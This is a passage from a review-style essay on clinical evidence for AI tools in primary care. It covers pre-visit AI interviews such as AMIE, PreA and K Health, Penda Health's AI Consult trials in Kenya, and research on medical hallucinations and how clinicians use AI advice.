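Doctors in these experiments also had almost no information that the AI lacked, because both worked from the same text or conversation. A GP who has pressed on the patient's abdomen, or who knows that the patient never complains, has independent grounds for overruling an AI, which should raise c and lower w. Real appointments also leave less time to read advice. A Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no significant reduction in treatment failures when clinicians had AI support.

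### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on AI for years may get worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its errors. Everett and colleagues list this among the risks. The trials described here cannot measure it, because they tested each doctor on a few cases and did not test them again later without AI.

The mammogram experiment gives an indirect reason for concern about trainees. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and they had built up that experience largely by reading images themselves. Trainees who see an AI's answer before forming their own may never become as good at resisting wrong suggestions. This is a reason for them to commit to a diagnosis first, even though Everett and colleagues' physicians scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's answer first. A proper test would assign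 trainees to work with or without AI for several years and then examine both groups without it.

Even a gradual decline would matter for a system that depends on review. If doctors caught 30% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, uncorrected errors in the example would rise from 2% to 3.5% of patients, even though the AI had not changed.

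## Clinic studies: AI interviews the patient and briefs the clinician

In most of the experiments with physicians, the doctor and the AI read the same case, so the AI could offer a second opinion but no new facts. An AI that interviews the patient before the appointment, often while the patient is at home, can add facts. It gives the clinician a summary before the visit, usually including possible diagnoses, which leaves more of the appointment for examining the patient and deciding what to do.

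Taking a patient's history without a doctor is an old idea. Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the Boston clinic study of AMIE, mention the Cornell Medical Index, a 1949 questionnaire that picked up relevant facts doctors had not drawn out. They also cite evidence that physicians often miss important parts of the history and interrupt patients within seconds. Every patient gets the same questions on a questionnaire, whereas a language model can follow up on an unexpected answer.

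### The Boston clinic study

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE at the hospital's primary care practice, where 56 attending physicians, 110 residents and 15 nurse practitioners look after about 40,000 patients. The study ran from April to November 2025. It appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October.

The patients had booked in-person or remote urgent care visits for a single problem, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text chat with AMIE that ended with a list of possible diagnoses. A board-certified internal medicine physician watched on a shared screen, then spoke to the patient on the same call to address any worries and correct mistakes. The clinician seeing the patient received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan,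 which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to patients or clinicians.

After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers moved it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a slight loss of quality. The main results combine patients from before and after the change.

#### Who took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. The researchers signed up 140 patients by phone, of whom 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. Technical failures and departures from the protocol account for 12 of the 14 unfinished chats. The other two patients booked for one reason but wanted to discuss another that the study excluded, a pregnancy-related matter in one case and a mental health matter in the other. Patients do not always tell booking staff what is troubling them, so an AI interviewer meant only for certain complaints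 will still encounter others.

Of the 100 patients who finished, 98 went on to their appointment, and the results cover those 98. About half were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60. Participants needed adequate English, an account on the clinic's website and a laptop or desktop computer, since the supervision did not work on a phone. They received $25, later raised to $50. The supervisors noticed that older patients needed more time, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists. Many of the people who would find the chat hardest probably never joined.

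#### Safety under supervision

The supervising physicians were to stop a chat if they feared immediate harm to anyone, if AMIE badly distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They stopped none of the 100 chats, but with a sample that small, the true rate of safety stops among similar patients could still be as high as 3%.

Supervisors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. The preprint describes three such cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. The published count is higher. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one chat with a hallucination (a false statement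 made up by the model) and five in which a supervisor added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six chats, or about one in 17. The "zero safety stops" figure does not include these interventions.

One clinician rated AMIE's briefing "somewhat harmful". According to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious. Listing it may have been reasonable, but a GP chooses when and how to mention a small chance of cancer, and can arrange a test in the same conversation. A patient who reads about it in a chat may have to wait five days for the appointment. In this study a doctor spoke to every patient straight after the chat, which must have limited the worry. A clinic that dropped this call to save money would lose that protection.

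The study could not test how AMIE handles an emergency, because clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care and AMIE referred nobody for it. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online, and such challenges can change a model's advice.

#### Was the diagnosis on the list?

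Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked this diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and anywhere on its list of up to seven in 90%. With a sample of 98, the true rate for first place could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 66%. The researchers did not score the clinicians' own lists against the final diagnosis, so AMIE's accuracy can't be compared with theirs.

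A laboratory result, scan or other test confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases. In the other 52, the clinician made the diagnosis without a test, as is common in general practice. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this untested group. These cases may have been easier, or AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis, since the clinician had often read its list first. If AMIE suggested a viral infection, the clinician agreed and the patient got better, "viral infection" would be recorded as the diagnosis and AMIE would be scored as correct, whether or not it was. The reviewers did not know what was on AMIE's list, but this does not remove the influence, because it would already have affected the recorded diagnosis. The 46 tested cases are more reliable evidence, and AMIE's accuracy in them was still high.

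#### Comparing AMIE's plans with the clinicians'

Eight internists, all co-authors of the paper, rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnosis lists and plans without being told which was which. Three of them rated each case. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

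Neither side worked under its normal conditions. The clinicians could examine the patient, open the record and read AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only what the patient typed. AMIE tended to write longer lists, so the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one to hide which was AMIE's. This removed some of AMIE's extra suggestions, good and bad. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite every plan in the same format.

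The disguise was imperfect, which may have affected the ratings. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, plausibly attribute the cost difference to AMIE's lack of the patient's record, a physical examination and experience of working in that clinic. For example, a doctor who has listened to a patient's chest and found it clear can skip an X-ray that an AI, unable to listen, has reason to request. Giving AMIE the record might narrow the gap, but it would still lack the examination, so an AI's plan may be less useful to a GP than the history it takes.

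#### What the clinicians did with the briefing

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of these, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE ran on a separate website, and research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked receiving it outside the time they set aside for preparation, because they then had to review the same patient twice. Software built into the clinic's record system could fix much of this.

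Of the 44 visits where clinicians had read the briefing, they found it helpful in 33 and unhelpful in four. In 57% of the 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The survey did not establish whether the changes were for the better. A clinician might have asked about a symptom that would otherwise have gone unmentioned, or ordered a needless test because AMIE had suggested a rare disease.

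The ten clinicians who saw the most patients in the study also gave interviews. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and found them often more detailed than the usual intake notes. They said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, and that they could check facts instead of collecting them, which left more time for advice. Patients told interviewers that AMIE used plain language and made them feel understood. In surveys, however, fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. They also rated it lower on trust than did the actors in earlier AMIE studies, who had no private information of their own to protect. Still, patients' attitudes towards AI in general improved after the chat and remained more positive after the appointment.

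Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The title's claim is based on how patients and clinicians felt. Because the study had no comparison group receiving usual care, it cannot show that visits were shorter or diagnoses better, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that it supports no numerical claim about benefit. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that because a doctor supervised every chat, the study "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without that supervision. The researchers conclude that the evidence does not yet support using such a system on its own for diagnosis, triage or management.

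### K Health at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, already runs a virtual urgent care clinic in which K Health's AI first questions patients in a structured chat. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) looked back at visits to this clinic. If the AI's confidence is high enough, it recommends a diagnosis and treatment, which the physician can see during the visit. Unlike AMIE, which is a language model, K Health's system is a set of machine-learning models trained to choose between known categories, with hand-written rules on top, according to Brodeur and colleagues.

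The study covered 461 visits between 12 June and 14 July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Physician reviewers compared what the AI had recommended after the chat with what the treating physician finally did. HealthDay gives the main results:

| | AI | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rated optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

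The reviewers rated the two equally good in the remaining 67.9% of visits, and the AI's and physician's recommendations matched in 56.8%. When the reviewers rated one higher, it was the AI about two-thirds of the time. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) draws the milder conclusion that physicians and AI have distinct strengths.

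The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, as HCPLive (2025) points out, and K Health funded the study. The sample also excluded visits in which the AI had low confidence, where a doctor's judgement matters most. The 77.1% is therefore weak evidence of how the AI would perform across a whole day's patients. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* adds that the reviewers needed a third expert to settle nearly 60% of disagreements, so many of the "better" and "worse" ratings concern decisions on which competent doctors differ.

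The largest gap in the evidence is whether the treating physicians read the AI's advice. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior researcher on the study and chief medical officer of the Cedars-Sinai Medical Network, told ConsultantLive that the major uncertainty was whether they had scrolled down to it. If they did not, the study compares an AI with doctors working largely without its advice, and the simplest improvement would be to move the advice up the screen. If they read it and did not follow it, they made the decision worse more often than better, as the dermatology physicians did with CORA. In some of these cases the doctor may have had a good reason that the record did not show.

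Zehavi Kugler, one of the researchers, told HCPLive that some doctors think urinary infections and colds are too trivial to need help with, and that the study shows they are wrong. The results suggest that doctors vary in how closely they follow guidelines on common problems. GPs see these problems every day, so consistently correct advice on them could be more useful than excellent advice on rare ones.

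### A randomised trial in China

The best evidence that a pre-visit interview saves time comes from a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two centres in China. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI that questions patients before a consultation, describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people who were about to see a specialist and analysed 2,069. Patients in the PreA groups spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report covering their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

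| | Without PreA | PreA, no staff help |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's consultation time | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.99 |

Patients who had used PreA also rated the physician as more attentive, even though the physician spent less time with them. Because patients were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, PreA very probably caused these differences. The Boston and Cedars-Sinai studies could not establish causation for their own systems.

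The chatbot saved doctors 1.27 minutes per patient, or 29%. A doctor who sees 30 patients in a session would save about 38 minutes. Patients spend longer in total, nearly seven minutes instead of four and a half, but some of that replaces time in a waiting room. A four-minute consultation leaves hardly any time to take a history, so the chatbot had a lot to add. A GP with longer appointments might save a smaller share of the time, or might use the minutes to ask about something else, which would be useful but wouldn't let the GP see more patients.

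Specialists also judged PreA's reports more helpful than those for the control group, but this was a weak comparison because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. A sheet on which patients described the problem in their own words would have been a fairer comparison and would have cost much less than PreA. In feedback at the end of their shifts, 56 of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful named history-taking among its most valuable features, which suggests that they valued more than its proposed diagnoses and tests. The time and communication results do not show whether care became more accurate, since a shorter visit with a satisfied patient can still end in the wrong diagnosis.

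The same review mentions a small, non-randomized study of another system, Spine-GPT, which recorded more complete histories on an 18-item measure.

### Google's trial with Included Health

Google is planning a larger test with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it on 3 February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial will recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare Google's AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care. It still needed ethics board approval when it was announced. Schaekermann and Chen do not give the number of patients or a date for results.

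A randomised trial would supply the comparison that the Boston study lacks, but its value will depend on what the researchers measure. Time saved and patient satisfaction are easy to measure, and the Chinese trial has already shown gains in both. It is harder to measure whether more patients get the right diagnosis, or whether fewer return within two weeks with the same problem. Serious missed diagnoses are rare in primary care, so a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a change in their rate. A trial in virtual care also could not detect the benefit of freeing time for hands-on examinations, because virtual visits don't include them.

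### When the summary is wrong

All these systems give the clinician an account of a conversation the clinician did not hear. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians rate AMIE's chats, diagnoses and plans, but did not list the accuracy of its summaries among the outcomes they measured. The Chinese specialists rated how helpful the reports were, but an inaccurate report can still seem helpful.

#### Invented details

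*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent test of how often models make things up in medicine, covering 11 models and seven medical tasks. The typical general-purpose model gave answers free of hallucinations 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the typical model with special medical training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind AMIE at the start of the Boston study, reached 87.6%, and more than 97% when told to reason step by step. The tasks covered medical reasoning and finding information, and the researchers counted any illogical or unsupported answer as a hallucination, so these figures are not error rates for summaries.

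The kind of error matters more here than the rate. Physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about cause or time, not to missing medical knowledge. AMIE's error about the date of a patient's surgery was of this sort. The chats took place after the model's training data ended, so it may have mistaken a recent operation for a future one. Such errors matter because a patient's history is largely a record of what happened when. If a patient started a new drug on Monday and developed a rash on Wednesday, the drug may have caused the rash, but a clinician reading a summary that swaps the two days would wrongly rule it out.

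Even if only one sentence in a hundred were wrong, about 18% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). A GP with 30 patients a day would therefore read five or six summaries with errors each day. Most of the errors would be harmless, but the GP could not tell in advance which ones.

In a survey of 70 clinicians by Kim and colleagues, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination from AI and 84.7% thought that such hallucinations could harm patients. The sample is small, and people who have seen a problem are more likely to answer a survey about it.

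Software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note can make the same mistakes. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, written at the London company Tortus AI, treats faithfulness to the original information as vital when a model summarises a consultation. A doctor checking a draft note was in the room and can notice that the patient never mentioned an allergy. To check the same detail in a pre-visit summary, a doctor has to find the passage in the transcript or ask the patient again, which takes time the summary should have saved. Error rates from note-writing software are therefore a poor guide to the harm that the same rate would do in a pre-visit summary, where doctors would catch fewer mistakes.

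#### Omissions

A missing fact is harder to notice than a false one because nothing in the summary looks odd. The patient may not mention it, the AI may not ask about it, or the AI may leave it out of the summary after the patient has mentioned it. Sending the clinician the transcript as well, as the Boston researchers did, helps only in the last case.

Of 98 chats, the Boston raters marked AMIE's questions about family history as inadequate in four, past illnesses in two and medicines in one. In 43 others, AMIE left out family history and the raters judged this acceptable. These are good results, but AMIE could not see patients' records, so it depended on what they remembered and chose to type. An AI with access to the record could ask a patient who lists two medicines about a third that the pharmacy dispensed last month.

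Omissions from a summary are also ambiguous. If the summary does not mention breathlessness, the patient may have denied it, or the AI may never have asked. When a patient has chest pain, a denial is reassuring, but if the AI did not ask, the clinician has to. Doctors' own notes have the same problem, though the doctor who wrote them may remember whether they asked.

#### A diagnosis that arrives too early

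The supervisors in Boston warned that a suggested diagnosis could anchor the clinician, who might then look mainly for evidence that fits it. This resembles automation bias, but it can happen before the clinician meets the patient. AMIE's first suggestion differed from the final diagnosis in 44% of cases, and its first three suggestions missed it in about a quarter. A hurried clinician who read only the top of the list would often start with the wrong diagnosis in mind.

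Brodeur and colleagues analysed AMIE's working notes after each message and found that it grew more confident as a chat went on, whether or not it was right, so its confidence would not have revealed its errors. In the unsuccessful chats, its list of possible diagnoses was already much less accurate after the first exchange and, unlike in the successful chats, did not improve with further questions. The researchers compare this to premature closure, a doctor's habit of settling on a diagnosis too soon. A long, thorough-looking transcript may therefore come from an AI that settled on a diagnosis early and chose its questions to fit. The researchers also doubt that showing clinicians the model's reasoning would make the clinicians more accurate.

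The patient sees the list as well. Clinicians in Boston liked the well-formed stories that patients brought to the appointment, but the AI's questions had partly shaped those stories. Someone who has spent 20 minutes answering questions about acid reflux may no longer mention that the pain began while they were carrying shopping upstairs. Asking the patient to tell the story again from the beginning would guard against this, but it would use up much of the time saved.

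Experiments with physicians suggest that the danger is real but not decisive. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who read GPT-4's opinion first scored slightly higher than those who gave their own first, though both groups had the full case in front of them. None of the clinic studies compared a history alone with a history plus suggested diagnoses. A study could easily test this by having the software show half the clinicians only the history until they had entered their own diagnoses.

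### What a good summary contains

Bahamonde (2026), a physician, argues in the essay *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that a good medical note separates what was observed, inferred and verified, and that hallucinations blur these distinctions. The essay adds that an unverified statement is not necessarily false. If a patient reports a penicillin allergy that is missing from the record, the summary should include it as the patient's report. Software that deleted everything it could not confirm would remove the allergy.

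For an invented patient of 54 with chest tightness, a summary built this way might contain lines like these:

| Kind of statement | Example | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's report | Tightness on climbing stairs for two weeks, gone after a few minutes' rest | Confirms it with the patient |
| From the record | Blood pressure tablets, last prescribed in May | Asks whether the patient still takes them |
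| AI's inference | Angina is possible, and so is acid reflux | Weighs it after taking a view |
| Not established | Whether the tightness spreads to the arm or jaw | Asks |

Software is most likely to omit the last line, which lists what it failed to find out, because models are trained to give complete answers. That line may be the most useful one for a GP, since it shows where to begin. Each red flag should likewise be marked as present, denied or not asked about.

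The AI's brief should give the reason for the visit in the patient's own words, along with anything else the patient hoped to discuss. Two of the 114 people who started a chat in Boston had a different problem from the one in the booking system. *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery*, a review of AI history-taking (anamnesis), raises the concern that turning a patient's story into structured data can have unintended consequences, and argues that these systems must be faithful to the story as well as complete. A patient who says "My chest feels like it did before Dad's heart attack" gives the GP the symptom, the family history and the fear behind the visit, while ticked boxes might keep only the first two.

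A clinician who did not have time to open the Boston transcripts would not have time for a four-page summary either. If the summary opened with a few lines of facts, each linked to the part of the chat it came from, the clinician could check any surprising fact in seconds. Suggested diagnoses could come further down, though the Cedars-Sinai experience shows that clinicians may not read advice placed below the first screen.

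## Clinic studies: AI checks the clinician's work during the visit

Some AI software checks the clinician's notes for mistakes while the patient is still in the room, rather than interviewing the patient before the appointment. Most of the evidence on it comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mainly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised work, and do much of the work that GPs do elsewhere.

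### From a button to a traffic light

Penda introduced its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to get comments on the patient's notes from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They thought 99% of the replies fitted local guidelines, and they found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one case GPT-4o took "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

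Clinicians left their notes unchanged after 62% of the replies. The reviewers judged that 115 replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, and 67 of these (58%) influenced the final notes at least in part. Clinicians acted on only about 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes. They therefore seem to have followed harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, but the counting method probably exaggerates the difference. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then kept the treatment could be counted as following harmful advice, although GPT-4o had changed nothing.

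The second version, from January 2025, needs no button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When the clinician finishes typing in one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. Its instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of problems at each level of severity. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

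- **Green** is a tick and means that GPT-4o found no problem.
- **Yellow** is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can keep the plan even after a red warning, and the patient sees none of this. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow warning flagged his fast heart rate. She then heard a murmur through a stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

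The timing and frequency of the warnings took a lot of adjustment. Penda first tried checking the notes only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red warnings for gaps in the history that no busy clinic would fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. At least one check still started out red in 45% of visits at the beginning of the 2025 study and 35% at the end. At the lower rate, a GP who sees 30 patients a day would get ten or more pop-ups.

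### The 2025 study with OpenAI

Penda and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran without showing its warnings, so the researchers could count them.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then began coaching, appointing enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to help the others and telling clinicians how they ranked on unresolved warnings. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with about 40% in the other group.

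To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the period after coaching began.

| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
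| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Calculated from these figures, the share of visits in which the physicians found a diagnostic error was about 35% without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the shares were about 57% and 49%. These rates are far higher than the one in the English record review, which counted only missed diagnostic opportunities. The physicians in the Penda study could mark down a treatment plan for omitting patient advice or a follow-up plan.

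Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. They did not know which group a visit came from, so random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference and is unlikely to have created one. A more important limitation is that they saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. A clinician who asks about allergies but does not write down the answer would look worse to the raters than one whom the software reminded to record it. The drop in errors was largest for the history, where this effect should be strongest. GPT-4.1 also rated the notes, and its ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, but Korom and colleagues accept that a language model may give better ratings to notes that another language model has already checked.

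The coaching seems to have helped. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

#### Why it could not show whether patients did better

Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% answered, and they may differ from those who did not.

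Patients' reports of how they feel are also a weak measure of the care they received. Patients who the reviewers thought had been given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been happier because they got the medicine they wanted. A clinician who followed the tool's advice and withheld an unnecessary antibiotic could score worse on this measure.

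Staff reported 12 safety incidents, including one death in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software had raised several red warnings that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, the tool had recommended oxygen for an infant who later died, but warnings did not display reliably at that early stage and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want a separate trial.

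### The randomised trial

That trial ran in all 16 clinics from 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, until July. *Nature Medicine* published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because a clinician who had seen a warning about one patient would remember it when treating the next. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, each clinician's patients form a cluster. Fifty-two clinicians had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. They saw 9,691 patients, 9,347 of whom are included in the main analysis.

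The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with the same unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor these two physicians knew which group a patient was in. A third physician settled any disagreement.

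| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 | 17 |
| Feverish patients treated correctly, including those rightly given no antibiotic | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnoses of high blood pressure in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The first row shows slightly more treatment failures with the tool, which seems to contradict the paper's main estimate, an odds ratio of 0.77. That ratio means the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported the estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, despite the higher raw count.

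The odds ratio adjusts for which clinic and clinician each patient saw, which matters because patients with and without the tool were very unevenly spread across clinics. Zimmerman contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. This kind of imbalance can make a helpful tool look harmful. Suppose the failure rate without the tool is 3% at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both. If the first clinic sees 1,000 patients with the tool and 400 without, and the second sees 100 and 600, the raw failure rates are about 2.3% with the tool and 1.8% without. Something like this probably happened in the trial, where the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Those 14 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

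The notes were clearly better with the tool. Six family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed only 19.5% of the warnings in full and 57% in part. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of cases.

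The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with it. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### How better decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

In the 2025 study, the tool removed about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, from roughly 570 to 498. In the trial, about 20 in every 1,000 patients without the tool had a treatment failure. If treatment errors caused all 20, about one error in 28 led to a failure, and removing 72 errors would prevent two or three failures, lowering the rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Some illnesses get worse even with perfect care, so the real gain would be smaller unless the warnings caught the most dangerous errors.

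A slightly more hopeful guess is that failures would fall by the same 16% as diagnostic errors, from 2.0% to 1.68%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0361 / 0.0032², or about 28,000 patients per group.

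This assumes that every patient provides independent information, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less. The researchers allowed for this by planning for one and a half times as many patients, which raises the requirement to about 42,000 per group. The trial had under 5,000, so it would have detected a fall to 1.68% only about 15% of the time.

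The researchers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, for which 9,000 patients were enough. In hindsight, this was very optimistic for a tool that removed about an eighth of treatment errors. Bilal Mateen, senior author and chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Still, the trial makes a large benefit unlikely, as its estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

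#### Other explanations

Sample size is only one possible reason for the result. Many common illnesses get better by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. About 60% of the patients had a fever or infection, and many of them would have recovered whatever the clinician did. The errors may also have been mostly minor. In the review of the first version, physicians saw a risk of severe or life-threatening harm in only 9% of the original notes.

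The two-week follow-up was also short. If the boy with the heart defect had gone home with a diagnosis of a cold and stayed well for those two weeks, he might never have counted as a treatment failure. A missed case of high blood pressure might not have counted either, because the damage takes years. But the tool did not lead to more diagnoses of high blood pressure, so a longer follow-up would not obviously have shown a benefit there.

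GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial began. A newer one would probably give better advice on problems that GPT-4o missed. It would help less with the warnings that GPT-4o did raise, because reviewers already approved of 92% of them and clinicians still followed few in full. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from earlier versions, because Penda had offered AI advice since early 2024. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes, or at least to write notes that passed the check.

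Another possible explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The tool did not improve antibiotic use for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure, which the researchers could count rather than judge from a general impression of the notes.

### A second opinion from someone who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this last explanation directly with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Later the physician compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

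The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and in 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and this rate was less than one percentage point lower after the AI's comments, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines (a drop of 2.5 points) but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

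Laboratory results were consistent with these findings. With the AI's help, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

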